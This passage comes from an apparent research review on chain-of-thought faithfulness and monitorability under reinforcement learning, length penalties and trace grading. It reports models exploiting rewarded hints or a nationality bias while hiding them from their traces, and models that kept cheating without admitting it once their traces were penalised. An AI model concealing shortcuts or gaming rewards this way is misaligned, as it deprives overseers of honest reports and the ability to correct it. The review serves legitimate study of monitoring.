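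Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% missing, the judges still gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3, compared with a reference average of 2.2. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores after being given the complete solution and the deleted steps, so the finding that judges are too generous depends partly on how strictly GPT-4.1 scores with that information.

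*C2-Faith* calls both properties faithfulness, but this report calls them support from earlier steps and completeness of the derivation. A judge could score perfectly on both and still be unable to tell a slip from a copied guess. All three judges are also well behind current models, so newer ones may do better.

### One comparison between two models

Jia and colleagues checked their information-flow measures against how often models acknowledged a hint. They gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B graduate-level science questions from GPQA with hints, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. They then used four judge models to check whether the traces acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen's traces did so in 89.4% of its cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%. If acknowledgement indicates faithfulness, a good measure should rate Qwen's traces higher.

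The entropy measure and both gradient shares ranked the models in the same order. KL-Nec ranked them in the opposite order, and the difference was statistically significant. In a separate experiment on a model trained to repair code, KL-DE changed erratically as the model's certainty varied, while Grad-DE changed much more smoothly. Jia and colleagues therefore use the gradient shares as their main measures.

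Two models are weak evidence for that choice, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are shares of the same total, so when one falls the other usually rises, and their agreement is little more evidence than a single success. The significance tests, which treat each trace as a separate observation, show that the models differ on each measure, but faithfulness may not be the reason. The models also differ in size and training, and if Qwen's traces were longer, that alone could have raised its Grad-Nec.

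Testing more models would help, since a measure has only a 1 in 120 chance of ordering five models correctly by luck. Another option is to compare traces from the same model that acknowledge the hint with those that don't, which would remove most of the differences between models.

KL-Nec may have been right. In this experiment the prompt contains the hinted answer, so a model that follows hints can still give that answer when the researchers block the trace. KL-Nec would then be small even for a trace that acknowledges the hint. The result may only show that a trace can accurately report a hint's influence without being necessary to the answer.

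### Does improving one measure improve the others?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compare measures by training on them. Their framework, FaithMATE, works as follows:

1. Sample several traces for each question.
2. Score them all with one measure.
3. Train the model to imitate the highest-scoring trace (SFT), or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one (direct preference optimisation, or DPO).
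4. Score the trained model's traces with the other measures.

They call a measure "contextual" if it works on the text, as the four editing tests and CC-SHAP do, and "parametric" if it changes the model's weights, as unlearning a reasoning step does. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Training target | Measures that might improve | Improved |
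|---|---|---|
| An editing test | The other editing tests | 96 of 144 cases (67%) |
| An editing test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | Editing tests and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |

Sun and colleagues call the relationship between the two families asymmetric and recommend unlearning as the more reliable target. The counts hardly support this, because 83% and 85% are almost the same, and the 55 cases leave out one poorly performing combination of model and training method. The sizes of the gains are better evidence. On the logic questions, training on filler tokens improved the unlearning score about 79% as much as training on that score directly, while training on early answering improved it only 23% as much. Training on unlearning improved both early answering and filler tokens in all 11 cases. The choice of editing test therefore matters a great deal, and a developer could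 easily choose a poor one.

Training that improves a model's score on one editing test sometimes worsens its score on another. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrase score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model should change its answer when 340 is changed to 360, but not when "17 × 20 = 340" is rewritten as "twenty seventeens make 340". Training that rewards sensitivity to edits may make the model react to both. Combining two separately trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B similarly raised the early-answering score from 0.12 to 0.38 but made the model's answers less stable under paraphrase.

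Measures can rise together without all detecting faithfulness. On one set of questions, accuracy also rose in every run, by 6 to 8 percentage points on average. In one example, the original model chose the right option while arguing against it, and the trained model gave a reason that supported its choice. Better agreement between the trace and the answer would improve most of these scores, even if the model had chosen its answer before it began to write. The measures' gains were also small, averaging 0.013 for SFT and 0.020 for DPO on scales at least one unit wide, so some of the improvements in the table may be noise. Sun and colleagues say that they test whether the measures agree, not whether they are valid.

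### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of these behavioural tests measures faithfulness. The tests change an input and compare the outputs, so they show only whether the outputs are consistent with one another. A faithful model should pass, but so could a model that produces its answers and explanations through separate internal mechanisms that happen to agree.

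One study ran eight existing tests on eleven models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. The table shows the share of explanations that each of six tests counted as faithful when the question was whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting words into the question | 65% | 58% |
| Planted cue | 1% | 100% |
| Early answering | 53% | 0% |
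| Filler tokens | 57% | 0% |
| Inserted mistake | 58% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 47% | 100% |

GPT-2 is a weak model whose output mostly stays the same when its input changes. Unchanged output counts as unfaithful when the change is a mistake and as faithful when it is a paraphrase, so GPT-2 scores 0% on the first test and 100% on the second.

Planted-cue tests measure whether a reasoning trace discloses a cue that influenced the answer, while early-answering tests measure whether the answer depends on the trace. Even perfect versions of the two tests would often disagree, so their disagreement is weaker evidence for the objection than it appears.

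The objection is also stronger for some kinds of explanation than for others. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, so comparing the two can only show whether they are consistent. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and is part of the model's input when it produces the answer. Changing the trace therefore changes part of the process, and if the answer changes too, the trace had a causal role. This test doesn't show what the words represent for the model or whether the trace omits something important.

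Another reply is to accept the behavioural definition. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) treats an explanation as faithful to the extent that it reflects and is consistent with the model's answering behaviour. One of its tests is to edit the explanation to support a different answer and check whether the model adopts that answer. This may be enough for someone who only wants to predict what a model will do, but not for an auditor who needs to know whether 418 came from a slip or from the professor, because a model could adopt the edited answer in either case.

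Parcalabescu and Frank would prefer researchers to look inside the model, and propose CC-SHAP as a small step in that direction. They don't claim that it measures faithfulness either. In the running example, the professor's guess could contribute heavily to both the answer and the false line 17 × 4 = 78. CC-SHAP would then be high, even though the trace never mentions the professor. They add that, even with full access to a model, nobody has settled how much the mechanisms behind an answer and its explanation must overlap for the explanation to be faithful.

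### When the instrument changes the result

All these comparisons depend on choices about how to sample and extract answers. A small exploratory study of GRPO on GSM8K shows how much those choices can matter. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems, using several rules for finding the answer in a response. Each pair of rows below describes a single training run.

| Reward | How the run was scored | Before | After |
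|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number anywhere in the response | The same rule | 37.7% | 49.8% |
| | Share of responses that use answer tags | 39.0% | 6.2% |
| Correct number inside answer tags | The same rule | 10.0% | 27.0% |
| | Last number in the response | 26.5% | 28.2% |
| Last number in the response is correct | The same rule, sampled answers | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| | Judge model, most probable answers | 46.0% | 32.0% |

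In the run that rewarded a correct number anywhere in the response, accuracy under the lenient rule rose by 12 points. A rule that counted only tagged answers would have shown accuracy falling from about 10% before training to at most 6.2% after. In the run that rewarded tagged answers, tagged accuracy nearly tripled, mostly because the model learned to use the tags.

The last run improved when the model sampled its answers according to their probabilities, but got worse when it always chose the most probable next token. This reversal is less certain than the effects of extraction because the judge scored only 50 problems, on which correct answers fell from 23 to 16, and the study used a single random seed.

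Most faithfulness tests have these problems too, because they begin by extracting an answer. If cutting a trace short makes the model leave out its answer tags, a strict extractor will record a changed answer when only the format has changed.

Random sampling can also make a model appear to depend on its trace. Suppose a model answers 408 in 80% of runs and 418 in the rest. Two runs with no edit will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If training raises the share of 408 to 95%, they will disagree only 9.5% of the time. An editing test that compares single sampled answers would then show a large fall in dependence, even if the model relied on its trace as much as before. Rerunning the unedited trace at every checkpoint would show how much of the fall came from sampling.

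## How faithfulness and accuracy move during outcome-only reinforcement learning

Noise from sampled answers matters less for CIR because it compares the model's probabilities for a single answer. Yu and colleagues used CIR and SR to compare Qwen2.5-3B before and after outcome-only training on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. They trained a separate copy of the model on each task, using 20,000 examples.

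### Forty tasks before and after training

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting those traces short barely changed the model's probability for its answer. Because each measure fell on nearly half of the tasks, the results are good evidence that outcome rewards don't reliably improve traces, but not that they usually make traces worse.

The result depended on the task. On geometry problems, the traces came to include slopes, line equations and a final intersection. On small sudoku puzzles, the trained model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers by checking each row, column and square, then answered without writing out any deductions. Llama-3.2-3B was trained on the same tasks, and by the end of training its entire trace on a similar puzzle called futoshiki was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

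Yu and colleagues then checked whether traces improved most on the tasks where accuracy did. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the tasks rank in the same order on both measures and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between the change in accuracy and the change in CIR was 0.17, which is not significant, because chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 31% of the time. The correlation for SR was 0.57, which chance would match or exceed about once in 10,000 times. On tasks where accuracy improved more, the traces tended to become easier for a second model to use, but there was no clear sign that the model being trained relied on them more. However, forty tasks are too few to rule out a moderate link with CIR, since a true correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with the result.

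SR fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 points, the increase needed for reliable gains in both CIR and SR. The 50-point threshold is approximate. In a separate run on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, and both measures also rose, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

Even there, higher scores did not guarantee sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues illustrate the improvement with one trace from the end of the MATH run. The problem asks for the area between *y* = |*x*| and *y* = 3 − |*x*|, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The trace gets the same area by wrongly describing the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. A verifier could still follow this trace to the right answer, and the model may well have relied on it.

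The control run without traces, described earlier, helps explain the falls. On average, training with traces gave higher accuracy than the control only on tasks where at least one of the two measures ended at 0.15 or higher, so on the other tasks the reward did little to favour useful reasoning. The researchers grouped the tasks by the final values of these measures, so the comparison can't show whether the model learned to use its traces because the task required them or for some other reason.

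### Monitorability over 800 steps

Comparing only the start and end of a run can miss a rise followed by a fall. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked g-mean² through 800 steps of GRPO, mostly with planted cues. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B on different types of data, with a reward based on correct answers and format. The table shows average gains for the two models on science, code, medical and general knowledge questions.

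| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early. Although monitorability rose on average, training Qwen3-4B on science lowered it slightly on science questions and substantially on code.

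Xiong and colleagues calculate these gains in a way that exaggerates the slowdown. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the late gain is measured from that best score. Suppose a model's true score stays at 0.40, but each measurement can be off by 0.03. Its best early score will be about 0.43, so it will seem to improve early and then decline if a later score is 0.40. Noise of this size couldn't produce an early gain of 0.17, but it could account for the late fall with mathematics.

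Questions that the cue barely affects could also produce a false decline, as they did in one run by Guan and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues kept cases where the cue changed as few as 5% of answers, so their results may have the same problem.

Instruction-following data, which trains models to satisfy constraints stated in a request, helped most when the researchers combined it with other data. For Qwen3-4B, the highest average g-mean² was 0.542 without this data, 0.633 with it in the mix, and 0.639 when the researchers added it as a second stage. For the smaller model, the scores were 0.420, 0.500 and 0.566. The two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, so part of their advantage may come from the extra training. With instruction-following data alone, the smaller model reached only 0.388 and became less accurate on other tasks.

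Accuracy was a poor predictor of monitorability. In the smaller model, the two rose together on mathematics but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. In Qwen3-4B, the correlation was negative on mathematics and positive on code.

Xiong and colleagues found two better predictors. The first was the entropy of the model's responses. Checkpoints with lower entropy usually had higher g-mean², with a correlation of −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training narrows the model's responses to a few patterns that are easier to monitor. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that RLVR changes a model's output distribution without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

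Attention also predicted monitorability, which was higher when the trace and the answer attended more to the prompt, and lower when the answer attended more to the trace. The test's design may partly explain this, because the cue is in the prompt and a model that attends more to the prompt has more opportunity to mention it. The same explanation could account for the benefit of instruction-following data, since training on it rewards attention to details in the prompt.

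Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains do not come from stronger reliance on the trace, but one of their experiments complicates this. They changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the model's answer changed with it. On most tasks, Qwen3-4B checkpoints with higher g-mean² followed the altered conclusion more often. The smaller model showed no consistent pattern. An intervention is better evidence of reliance than attention weights, so Qwen3-4B may have come to rely on its traces more. It could also have been copying the conclusion without using the steps before it.

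### The developers' larger runs

Anthropic expected harder training tasks to make Claude use its trace more and therefore mention cues more often. Its researchers trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems with outcome rewards. The rate at which Claude mentioned cues rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off. Even with much more training, it didn't rise above 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA. If those were the levels reached after the relative gains, the rates began at about 17% and 14%.

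Guan and colleagues measured monitorability during two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs and reported that it increased in the early steps, then changed little (*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI, 2025). They caution that these are only two data points and that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

These curves have a similar shape to the results from Xiong and colleagues, but they seem to conflict with the 19 tasks on which CIR fell and with the declines in hinted arithmetic and in vision-language models. For vision-language models, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that a judge generally rated traces as less faithful after training. Much of the conflict disappears when we consider the measures separately, because how often a model discloses a cue and how much it depends on its trace can move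 in opposite directions.

Suppose a model needs written working to compute 17 × 24, and the prompt includes the professor's guess in 100 runs. The model copies the guess in 40 runs and mentions the professor in 7 of those, so the verbalisation rate is 17.5%. After training, it recalls the product without any working, so CIR falls. It also copies the guess in only 25 of 100 runs. If it still mentions the professor in 7 of those, the verbalisation rate rises to 28%, but only because silent copying became less common.

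The training tasks also matter. The developers trained on difficult problems where written reasoning is likely to help, while models could learn many of the ReasoningGym tasks without it.

### When the reward favours a shortcut

Even when training makes a model verbalise more, the model may not disclose a shortcut it learns from the reward. In a second experiment, Anthropic planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing them. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of its traces. It often wrote an argument for the wrong answer, and sometimes switched to that answer abruptly with no justification.

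*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, found a similar result with a bias that the prompt did not point out. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make loan decisions and rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. Within about 150 steps, the model learned the rule, and its decisions on new applicants matched it 99.5% of the time. The model never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, mostly in descriptions of the applicant, compared with 42.8% before training.

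The model adjusted its reasons instead. When expenses exceeded income by $1,090, the shortfall was a minor concern in the trace for a Canadian applicant but a high risk in the trace for an otherwise identical American.

The researchers then took traces that did not mention nationality and changed the nationality in the prompt while keeping the trace fixed. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. If the model had gone straight from nationality to decision, nearly all of them would have flipped, so most of the influence passed through a trace that did not disclose it. The model would score highly on a dependence test, but an auditor reading its traces would not find the rule it had learned. Part of the 85% could come from the model copying a conclusion the trace already implied, but that would still be influence through the trace.

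### A gap that opens and then closes

A mismatch between traces and answers in the middle of training may be temporary. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, such as finding the tallest of three people. The models had to write out the relevant facts before answering. The researchers defined the "unfaithfulness gap" as the share of responses with a correct answer but an incorrect trace.

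The gap between answer accuracy and trace accuracy was close to zero at first because the model could produce neither correct answers nor correct traces. It widened as the model began to give correct answers with wrong or missing reasoning steps, then closed as the traces became correct too. The gap peaked higher and closed later on harder versions of the tasks. After 200,000 training steps on the three-person comparison, 96% of answers and 95% of traces were correct for people who had not appeared in the training problems.

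Part of the gap may come from guessing. A model that has learned only to name one of the three people will be right a third of the time, whatever its trace contains. Guessing doesn't explain why the peak was higher with more people, since a lucky guess becomes less likely as the number of people grows. On sorting tasks, the scoring also creates a gap. The answer score gives credit for each name in the right position, while the combined score requires the whole answer and trace to be right. A partly correct list therefore adds to the gap even if it matches the trace.

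More importantly, this was supervised training. The model had to predict every token of correct traces, so training kept pushing the traces towards correctness after the answers were right. An outcome reward doesn't do this, since GRPO makes no update once every answer in a group is right. The experiment supports testing more than one checkpoint, but it gives little reason to expect the gap to close during outcome-only training.

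A trained model can also still give wrong answers after mostly correct intermediate steps. On a task of finding the one item common to two lists, the trained model got 93% of the steps right but only 1% of the answers.

### Changes from one training stage to the next

Reinforcement learning usually follows other training stages that also affect faithfulness. Dhoot ran a cue test on four public Olmo 3 checkpoints: the pretrained model, then the models after SFT, after preference training with DPO, and after RLVR, the final stage. Each checkpoint gave 20 responses to each of 100 questions that the models could usually answer. The cue was a false answer in metadata, and concealment was the share of cue-following responses whose traces hid the cue's influence.

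| Checkpoint | How often it followed the cue | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | About one response in ten | Highest |
| After SFT | Nearly twice as often, the highest rate | 43%, the lowest |
| After DPO | Slightly less often | Above 50% |
| After RLVR | Least often | Little changed from DPO |

The pretrained model's result is weak evidence about faithfulness. In most of the responses counted as concealment, the model wrote tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question. In others, it wrote nothing before its answer.

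After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the metadata, and then gave the metadata's answer anyway. After DPO, it more often changed a number, dropped a minus sign or reinterpreted the question to reach the planted answer. In this model family, preference training reduced disclosure more than RLVR did. Someone who compared only the SFT and final checkpoints might have attributed the drop to RLVR.

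The RLVR result also depends on what counts as disclosure. When the final model followed the cue, it usually didn't cite the planted answer. In 72% of these cases, it referred to other parts of the metadata, such as a stated success rate, which a lenient judge might accept as an acknowledgement. Dhoot found a similar pattern on a smaller set of GPQA questions. But all the results come from one model family, and they don't show what happened during the RLVR stage.

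Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared the SFT and reinforcement learning checkpoints of Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write reasoning before planning a path. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether each checkpoint's response fitted the scene and whether the two responses differed substantially. The researchers also measured how far each planned path was from an expert driver's.

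Better driving was weak evidence of better reasoning. The model trained with reinforcement learning improved its sideways positioning most reliably when its reasoning was also better, but it often planned a better path than the SFT model when neither model's reasoning fitted the scene, and even when the SFT model's reasoning was better. Its planning along the direction of travel improved about as much with ungrounded reasoning as with grounded reasoning, as long as the two responses were similar.

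Each of these comparisons used only a fraction of the 200 scenes, so the differences between them are uncertain. Alpamayo's training also wasn't entirely outcome-based, because it included simple checks that the reasoning and the action agreed. These checks should have strengthened the link, which makes its weakness more notable. But they covered only the last step, so the model could misdescribe the road and still pass by describing its manoeuvre correctly.

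### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different properties, and one experiment shows this within a single training run. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to rate image quality, with a reward based on human ratings. They then swapped traces between images and between models. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' ratings and people's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

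| Model | With its own trace | With a trace about another image | With the other version's trace for the same image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.876 |
| 7B, after training | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.879 |
| 32B, before training | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.792 |
| 32B, after training | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.659 |

Training made the 7B model's traces much more useful. Giving them to the untrained model raised its correlation from 0.601 to 0.876. But the trained model did almost as well with the untrained model's traces, and it lost little when given a trace about the wrong image. A test of usefulness would therefore show the improvement in the traces but miss the model's reduced reliance on them, which a test of dependence would detect.

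Even the dependence result needs careful interpretation, because the 7B model did not need the content of its traces before training either. When the researchers replaced the untrained model's traces with filler, its correlation rose slightly, by 0.05. A trace about the wrong image did mislead the untrained model badly, and training mostly removed that weakness.

#### Task difficulty

Anthropic's expectation that harder training tasks would increase faithfulness has mixed support. Yu and colleagues' MATH results fit it, as do Wang and colleagues' results on logic puzzles, where most of the trained model's statements followed from the premises. But after 400 steps of training on mathematics problems, Xiong and colleagues' smaller model had an average g-mean² of 0.39 with easy problems, 0.36 with a mixture and 0.21 with hard ones.

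A likely explanation is that hard tasks improve traces only if the model learns to solve them. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Qwen2.5-0.5B got better at 25.6% of these during training. It never improved on another 30.2%, although it sometimes answered them correctly and received the reward. Its correct responses to those problems often contained incoherent or false steps. Increasing the share of correct responses in the training data didn't help, so a shortage of rewards was not the main obstacle.

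Anthropic found that models disclosed cues less on harder questions, and so did Xiong and colleagues, who suggest that a model that can't derive an answer may lean on the cue without explaining how it got there. Tests of dependence tend to show more dependence on harder questions, since a model usually needs its trace more to answer them. Moving from easy to hard test questions can therefore lower measured disclosure and raise measured dependence without any change in the model.

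#### The starting checkpoint

Outcome rewards can reinforce only what a model already writes at least occasionally. In the 40-task study, traces that scored high before training tended to score high afterward, with a correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. On eight tasks with very low scores, outcome-only training reduced average CIR from about 0.10 to 0.05. When Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 64 example traces for each task, the same reward raised CIR to about 0.4.

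The loan study found a related pattern across other biases, such as age and occupation. Training tended to make the model cite an attribute more if the untrained model's decisions were more often correct when it cited that attribute, and less if they were less often correct. The untrained model almost never cited nationality, so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce.

Different starting points may also explain why Xiong and colleagues saw early rises that were absent from many of the 40 tasks. Their models had already learned to write long traces, while Yu and colleagues started from ordinary chat models. But a better starting point doesn't guarantee that the trace will matter. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which of two research ideas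 would do better on a benchmark. Reinforcement learning alone produced incomplete traces, so they first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning. The resulting model wrote coherent justifications and predicted 71.35% of the results correctly, but a version fine-tuned to give only the answer reached 77.1%.

#### Model size

The smallest model that Yu and colleagues trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. At 7 billion parameters, SR ended high on more tasks, though CIR still fell close to zero on some. In the image experiment, the larger model also remained more dependent on its trace. A trace about the wrong image lowered the correlation by 0.43 for the trained 32B model but by only 0.08 for the trained 7B model.

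OpenAI's results seem to show the opposite. It pretrained a series of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much computing power as the smallest, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning data. At the same accuracy, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. OpenAI suggests that a larger model can do more of its reasoning internally.

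These findings can both be true, because OpenAI held accuracy constant and let the length of reasoning vary, while the other two studies compared models trained with the same recipe. A larger model might use a long trace better than a small model and still need a shorter one to reach the same accuracy. The evidence on model size is limited, because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of the middle sizes didn't fit the trend.

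## Training that presses on the trace itself: length limits, graded reasoning and reasoning without text

An outcome reward does not depend on what the trace contains, but other training methods act on the trace directly. Developers reward shorter traces because every token adds time and expense. A grader may score the reasoning along with the answer, sometimes by accident. Some researchers replace the written steps with internal states that contain no text.

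### Three ways to shorten a trace

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three methods that treat length differently:

- **ThinkPrune** cuts off every response at a fixed number of tokens, then checks the answer. A response that hasn't reached its answer by then gets no reward. One that was already short enough is under no pressure to shrink.
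- **L1** puts a target length in the prompt and subtracts α × |target − length| from the reward for correctness. A response that is too short loses as much as one that is too long.
- **Group length penalty (GLP)** compares each response with the others to the same question. It computes λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest) and adds βλ to the reward for a correct answer. A wrong answer gets this term only when it is negative, so the model earns nothing for being wrong quickly.

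The constants α and β set the strength of the pressure. The table shows the rewards for four hypothetical responses to 17 × 24, with a ThinkPrune limit of 250 tokens, an L1 target of 200, α = 0.001 and β = 0.2.

| Response | ThinkPrune | L1 | GLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, answers 408 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 200 tokens, answers 408 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 300 tokens, would answer 408 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
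| 100 tokens, answers 418 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

ThinkPrune stops pushing once responses fit the limit. GLP keeps favouring the shortest correct response in the group, however short the group has become.

The researchers tested the L1 models at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which made five settings for each model and 15 in all. NSG, which measures how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings.

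| Model and method | Reduction in trace length | NSG before | NSG after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, GLP | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | 42% | 29.8% | No loss |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | 29% | 38.4% | No loss |

GLP removed a similar share of the text from both Qwen models, but NSG fell in one and rose in the other. Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated more strongly with the change in how consistently the model answered (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

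Inconsistent answers lower the highest NSG that any explanation could reach. On Olmo3-7B, this maximum fell by as much as 26 points, to 47.1%. The original model's traces had reached a little over half of their maximum. The same share of the lower maximum would be an NSG of about 25%, so inconsistency alone could explain most of a fall from 38.4% to 21%.

On the diabetes questions, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and glucose appeared in its traces as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half of samples for prediabetic patients and a quarter of samples for patients with normal glucose. Prediabetic glucose still appeared in the traces as the main risk factor, but NSG on these questions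 fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that the training mostly made the models less predictable and did less damage to the traces themselves. That fits the numbers. Reasoning less may have made the answers erratic, but whatever the cause, users are less able to predict how the model will treat the next patient. The effect also varied. On the bank marketing questions, L1 made Qwen3-4B more consistent and raised its NSG by about 20 points.

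Some of the loss does come from the traces. Before training, they slightly lowered predictors' accuracy on related questions where the model changed its answer. After training, they lowered accuracy on those questions by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

### Why monitorability held up better

The same researchers tested whether a monitor could still detect a cue's influence. One set of cues revealed a user's opinions, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. The other set added a sentence to a medical question, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. They scored the monitor with g-mean², the product of its true positive and true negative rates.

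For the users' opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some traces were 70% shorter. For the medical cues, most models lost 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a target of 512 tokens, where all three models lost more than 0.2 and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The results probably differ from NSG because acknowledging a cue takes little space. One sentence is enough to connect an answer to a user's politics, and even the shortest traces opened with a summary of the user's profile. Describing how ten features of a patient record would affect a decision takes more space. Inconsistency also matters less here because the monitor has to explain a change that has already happened, while NSG requires a prediction about another question.

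Heavy compression eventually removed many of the acknowledgements. At the 512-token target, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 40% of responses that gave the cued medical answer, compared with 6% before training. In Qwen3-4B's traces, the share of cases where the cue appeared as agreement with a clinical argument, rather than as a reason for the answer, rose from 11% to 37%.

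The size of the loss correlated (0.68) with how much a model's traces had shrunk relative to their original length. Absolute length predicted the loss poorly. At the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. This doesn't contradict Guan and colleagues' finding that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, because they varied how long models reasoned when answering and didn't train them to be brief.

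Earlier evidence on length penalties was mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues, which found that the penalties had no consistent effect on monitorability, and a 2026 study by Kaufmann and colleagues, which found that they reduced it in toy tasks. The comparison by Lewis-Lim and colleagues is broader, but its models have at most 8 billion parameters and were trained only on mathematics, and it doesn't include long tasks with tools.

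### When a grader sees the reasoning

A length limit affects how much a model writes in its trace, while a grader that reads the trace can affect what the model writes. The result of such grading depends on whether the model changes the penalised behaviour or only how it describes that behaviour.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised signs of cheating in traces and found that the models kept cheating without stating the intention. This is probably because the penalty makes sentences about cheating less likely but does much less to discourage cheating that still earns the task reward.

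The number of admissions in traces can therefore be a misleading measure of progress. Suppose a model cheats in 1,000 runs, and 900 of the traces contain an admission. After a penalty on the trace, it cheats in 700 runs, and 450 of the traces contain one. Cheating has fallen by 30%, but a count of admissions alone would suggest that it had halved. Cheating without an admission has risen from 100 runs to 250.

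OpenAI's 2026 review of its own accidental grading was more reassuring. Models that scored responses during reinforcement learning had mistakenly been given access to the traces. OpenAI discovered this by running a new system for detecting such errors on past training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, adds that Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed traces in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three Claude models.

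OpenAI offered three kinds of evidence that the damage was small:

- Graders that saw the trace disagreed with graders that didn't about as often as two versions of the blind grader with slightly different instructions disagreed with each other.
- Monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
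- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded traces and looked for changes in properties such as how confident they sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the pressure was not enough to change the properties tested.

The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise raise. The other 20% remains because the tests could miss small effects. For example, if two blind graders disagree 3% of the time, a comparison with them could fail to detect that the trace changes the score 1% of the time.

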